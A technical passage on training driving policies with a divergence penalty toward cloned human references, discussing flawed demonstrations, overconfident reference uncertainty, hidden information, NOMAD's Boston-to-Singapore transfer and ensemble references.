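Recorded drivers speed, follow too closely and misjudge gaps. *CaRL* reports that replayed human drives score 93.5 out of 100 on nuPlan in non-reactive traffic, which gives a rough idea of how often human driving breaks the benchmark's rules. The missing points could come from speeding, harsh braking, small safety margins or faults in the recordings, and the average score does not separate these causes.

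In Huang and colleagues' study, a policy could learn poor judgement from its demonstrations without any loss of measured success. The policies trained with the aggressive and cautious references both succeeded in 96 per cent of tests, but each kept the style of its demonstrations. Successful left turns took 14.3 seconds on average with the aggressive reference and 19.6 seconds with the cautious one. The aggressive reference gave a higher success rate during training, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulated cars yield to a car that pushes in. Real drivers may not, so a designer who chose between the two references by success in this simulator could pick the more dangerous one.

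Testing on new roads can detect a different problem, where the policy has only memorised what its reference does on the training roads. For this reason, *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023), which studies learning from an imperfect teacher, uses 100 scenes in the MetaDrive driving simulator for training and 50 others for testing. However, new roads would not expose an aggressive habit if the simulated traffic on them also always gave way.

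Processing the recordings can introduce errors that the drivers did not make. NOMAD inferred the human actions in its Singapore recordings and replayed them in simulation. With the exact actions, every car reached its goal and the realism score was 0.858. Rounding each movement to one of 256 values per dimension reduced the share of cars that reached their goals to 88 per cent and the score to 0.806. A policy trained on the rounded actions therefore learns from a less accurate record of human driving.

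Which recorded vehicles a model imitates also matters. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained one behavioural-cloning model on the recording car's drives and another on those of randomly chosen vehicles. When the models controlled the recording car, the first reached its goal 73 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent. The recording car's more accurate position data may explain part of the gap. But the drives also differed, and the first model reached its goal only 51 per cent of the time when it controlled randomly chosen vehicles.

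### Situations that the recordings do not cover

Human recordings contain few near-crashes, and designers sometimes remove even those. Huang and colleagues kept only successful demonstrations, so their reference could only extrapolate from those when a turn went badly wrong.

Such guesses can also be overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied cloned models that give a bell curve over actions, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the curve was fairly narrow near the demonstrations and even narrower away from them, where it should have widened because the model had no data. Standard training fits the network to the demonstrated situations but does not constrain its uncertainty elsewhere.

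For a policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the policy-first divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

If both standard deviations are 0.2 and the means are 0.2 apart, the divergence is 0.5. Reducing only the reference's standard deviation to 0.02 raises the divergence to about 97. The penalty is then largest where the reference is least reliable. Rudner and colleagues also prove that the training gradient grows without limit as $\sigma_0$ approaches zero, and they found that this made learning slow and unstable.

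A minimum value for $\sigma_0$ prevents the numerical explosion, but the penalty still draws the policy towards a poor mean as strongly as it would towards a good one.

### Information that the policy lacks

A person may act on something the policy cannot observe. In Huang and colleagues' simulator, the human driver watched the road from the driver's viewpoint, but the policy received an overhead image only 32 metres wide, centred on its own car. A car approaching at 10 m/s enters that image about 1.6 seconds before it reaches the centre.

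Suppose the image shows an empty road, but half the time a car is approaching just outside it. A person waits if they notice a car and sets off if they don't. A clone trained on the images learns to set off half the time, whether or not a car is coming. A policy that matches this clone exactly receives no penalty, yet pulls out in front of half the approaching cars. Huang and colleagues found the cautious style harder to learn and mention ambiguity about when to start crossing. A narrow view could contribute to that ambiguity, but they did not test a wider one.

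The direction of the penalty matters when the reference has a wider view than the policy, as in SPACeR. Suppose a car hidden from the policy is present 10 per cent of the time, and the reference chooses correctly between waiting and going 99 per cent of the time. A policy that minimises only the penalty sets off 89 per cent of the time under the reference-first form, as often as the reference does, and 97.5 per cent of the time under the policy-first form. The policy-first form therefore gives even less weight to the rare hidden car.

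In this example, no policy with the narrow view can reduce its average policy-first divergence below 0.44. Missing information can therefore make a constraint impossible to satisfy. If $\epsilon$ is below the lowest divergence the policy can reach, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the task reward hardly affects the policy.

### A reference from the wrong city

NOMAD uses a reference policy trained in a different place from where the new policy will drive. Its main test moves a policy from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left. The developers cloned a policy from 3,200 Boston scenes and used it as both the starting point for training and the frozen reference. They then trained by self-play on Singapore maps for 1 billion steps, with a reference-first penalty.

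The training traffic is synthetic. A generator places cars in lanes, draws their speeds and chooses goals further along connected lanes. Each car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward has no rule about which side to drive on, but the cars' starting lanes, headings and goals supply much of that information.

In the results below, a car succeeds if it gets within two metres of its goal in nine seconds, even if it collides on the way. NOMAD's figures are ranges because some policies saved during training score higher on success and others on realism.

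| Policy, tested in Singapore | Success (%) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston clone, not adapted | 42 | 0.680 |
| Clone of Singapore drivers | 55 | 0.701 |
| Pure self-play on Singapore maps | about 99 | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94 | 0.757–0.770 |
| Singapore drivers' actions, rounded | 88 | 0.806 |

NOMAD succeeds somewhat less often than pure self-play but drives substantially more realistically. Pure self-play lacked both the cloned starting point and the penalty, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Varying the penalty weight gives better evidence that the penalty itself matters, because realism rose with the weight.

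Most of the improvement over the Boston clone came from staying on the road. The share of drives that failed and left the road fell from 36 to 0.9 per cent. The map component of the realism score rose from about 0.55 to 0.87, but the component for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The policy therefore learned Singapore's roads but lost some of the human smoothness that the Boston reference was supposed to preserve. In most of the remaining failures, the car ran out of time without crashing or leaving the road.

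Driving on the other side of the road explains only a small part of the original failure. When the developers mirrored Singapore's maps so that traffic drove on the right, the Boston clone improved only slightly. NOMAD also brought similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where everyone drives on the right. The side of the road did matter in one test of the transfer from Singapore to Boston, where the unadapted Singapore clone kept left and hit an oncoming car head-on, while NOMAD's policy kept right.

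Self-play on maps of Singapore improved the clone's results there much more than self-play on maps of Boston. Adding recorded drives from Singapore to both the cloning and the self-play brought only a modest further gain.

These results are stronger evidence about roads than about local driving customs. The typical distance to the nearest car is 124 metres in the generated scenes, compared with 27 metres in the recorded test scenes, so the policy gets little practice negotiating with nearby cars. The NOMAD paper acknowledges that a map does not capture local courtesy or informal signals. The method also uses some observations of local traffic. The maps have no posted speed limits, so the generator instead uses the highest starting speed recorded on each stretch of road, and any speeding in those recordings raises the simulated cars' starting speeds.

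### Relying on the reference only where it is confident

If a reference reports its uncertainty accurately, the penalty can weaken automatically where data are scarce. Huang and colleagues tested this in driving by cloning five networks from the same demonstrations, with different random starting values and data order. They combined the networks' means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ into one bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance

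$$\sigma^2=\frac15\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\left(\frac15\sum_i\mu_i^2-\mu^2\right)$$

The first term is the average spread that the networks predict for human behaviour. The bracket measures how much the networks' means differ, which tends to increase in unfamiliar situations. Suppose each network has a standard deviation of 0.1 and their means are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The combined standard deviation is 0.3. If a policy's mean is 0.3 away from the combined mean, the distance-dependent part of the penalty is 0.5, compared with 4.5 for a single network with the same mean as the combination and a standard deviation of 0.1.

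They compared this reference with a single network and with a bell curve of fixed width. The figures are again percentages of 50 test drives:

| Reference | Left turn, aggressive | Left turn, cautious | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 90 | 84 | 66 |
| Single network | 96 | 90 | 72 |
| Five networks | 96 | 96 | 84 |

The advantage is largest in the roundabout, where the reference alone drove worst. The 12-point gap between one network and five is only six drives, about one and a half times its standard error, and each row shows only the best policy from training. The trend is plausible but needs a larger test. With five networks, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 40 also raised success from 60 to 84 per cent in the roundabout and from 70 to 96 per cent on the cautious left turn.

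Rudner and colleagues instead propose a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty is guaranteed to increase away from its data. It removed the instability and clearly improved results in simulated walking and hand manipulation, but they did not test it in driving.

Neither method helps when the reference is confidently wrong. Five networks cloned from Boston drivers would probably all keep right in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, and five cloned from drivers who speed would all speed. The designer then has to correct the reference through the task reward or leave the unreliable behaviour out of the penalty. In racing, Subosits and colleagues left out differences in speed and penalised distance from the driver's line. On public roads, leaving out speed would avoid copying drivers who speed, but it would also remove information about how fast people drive, which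 a reward for arrival doesn't provide.
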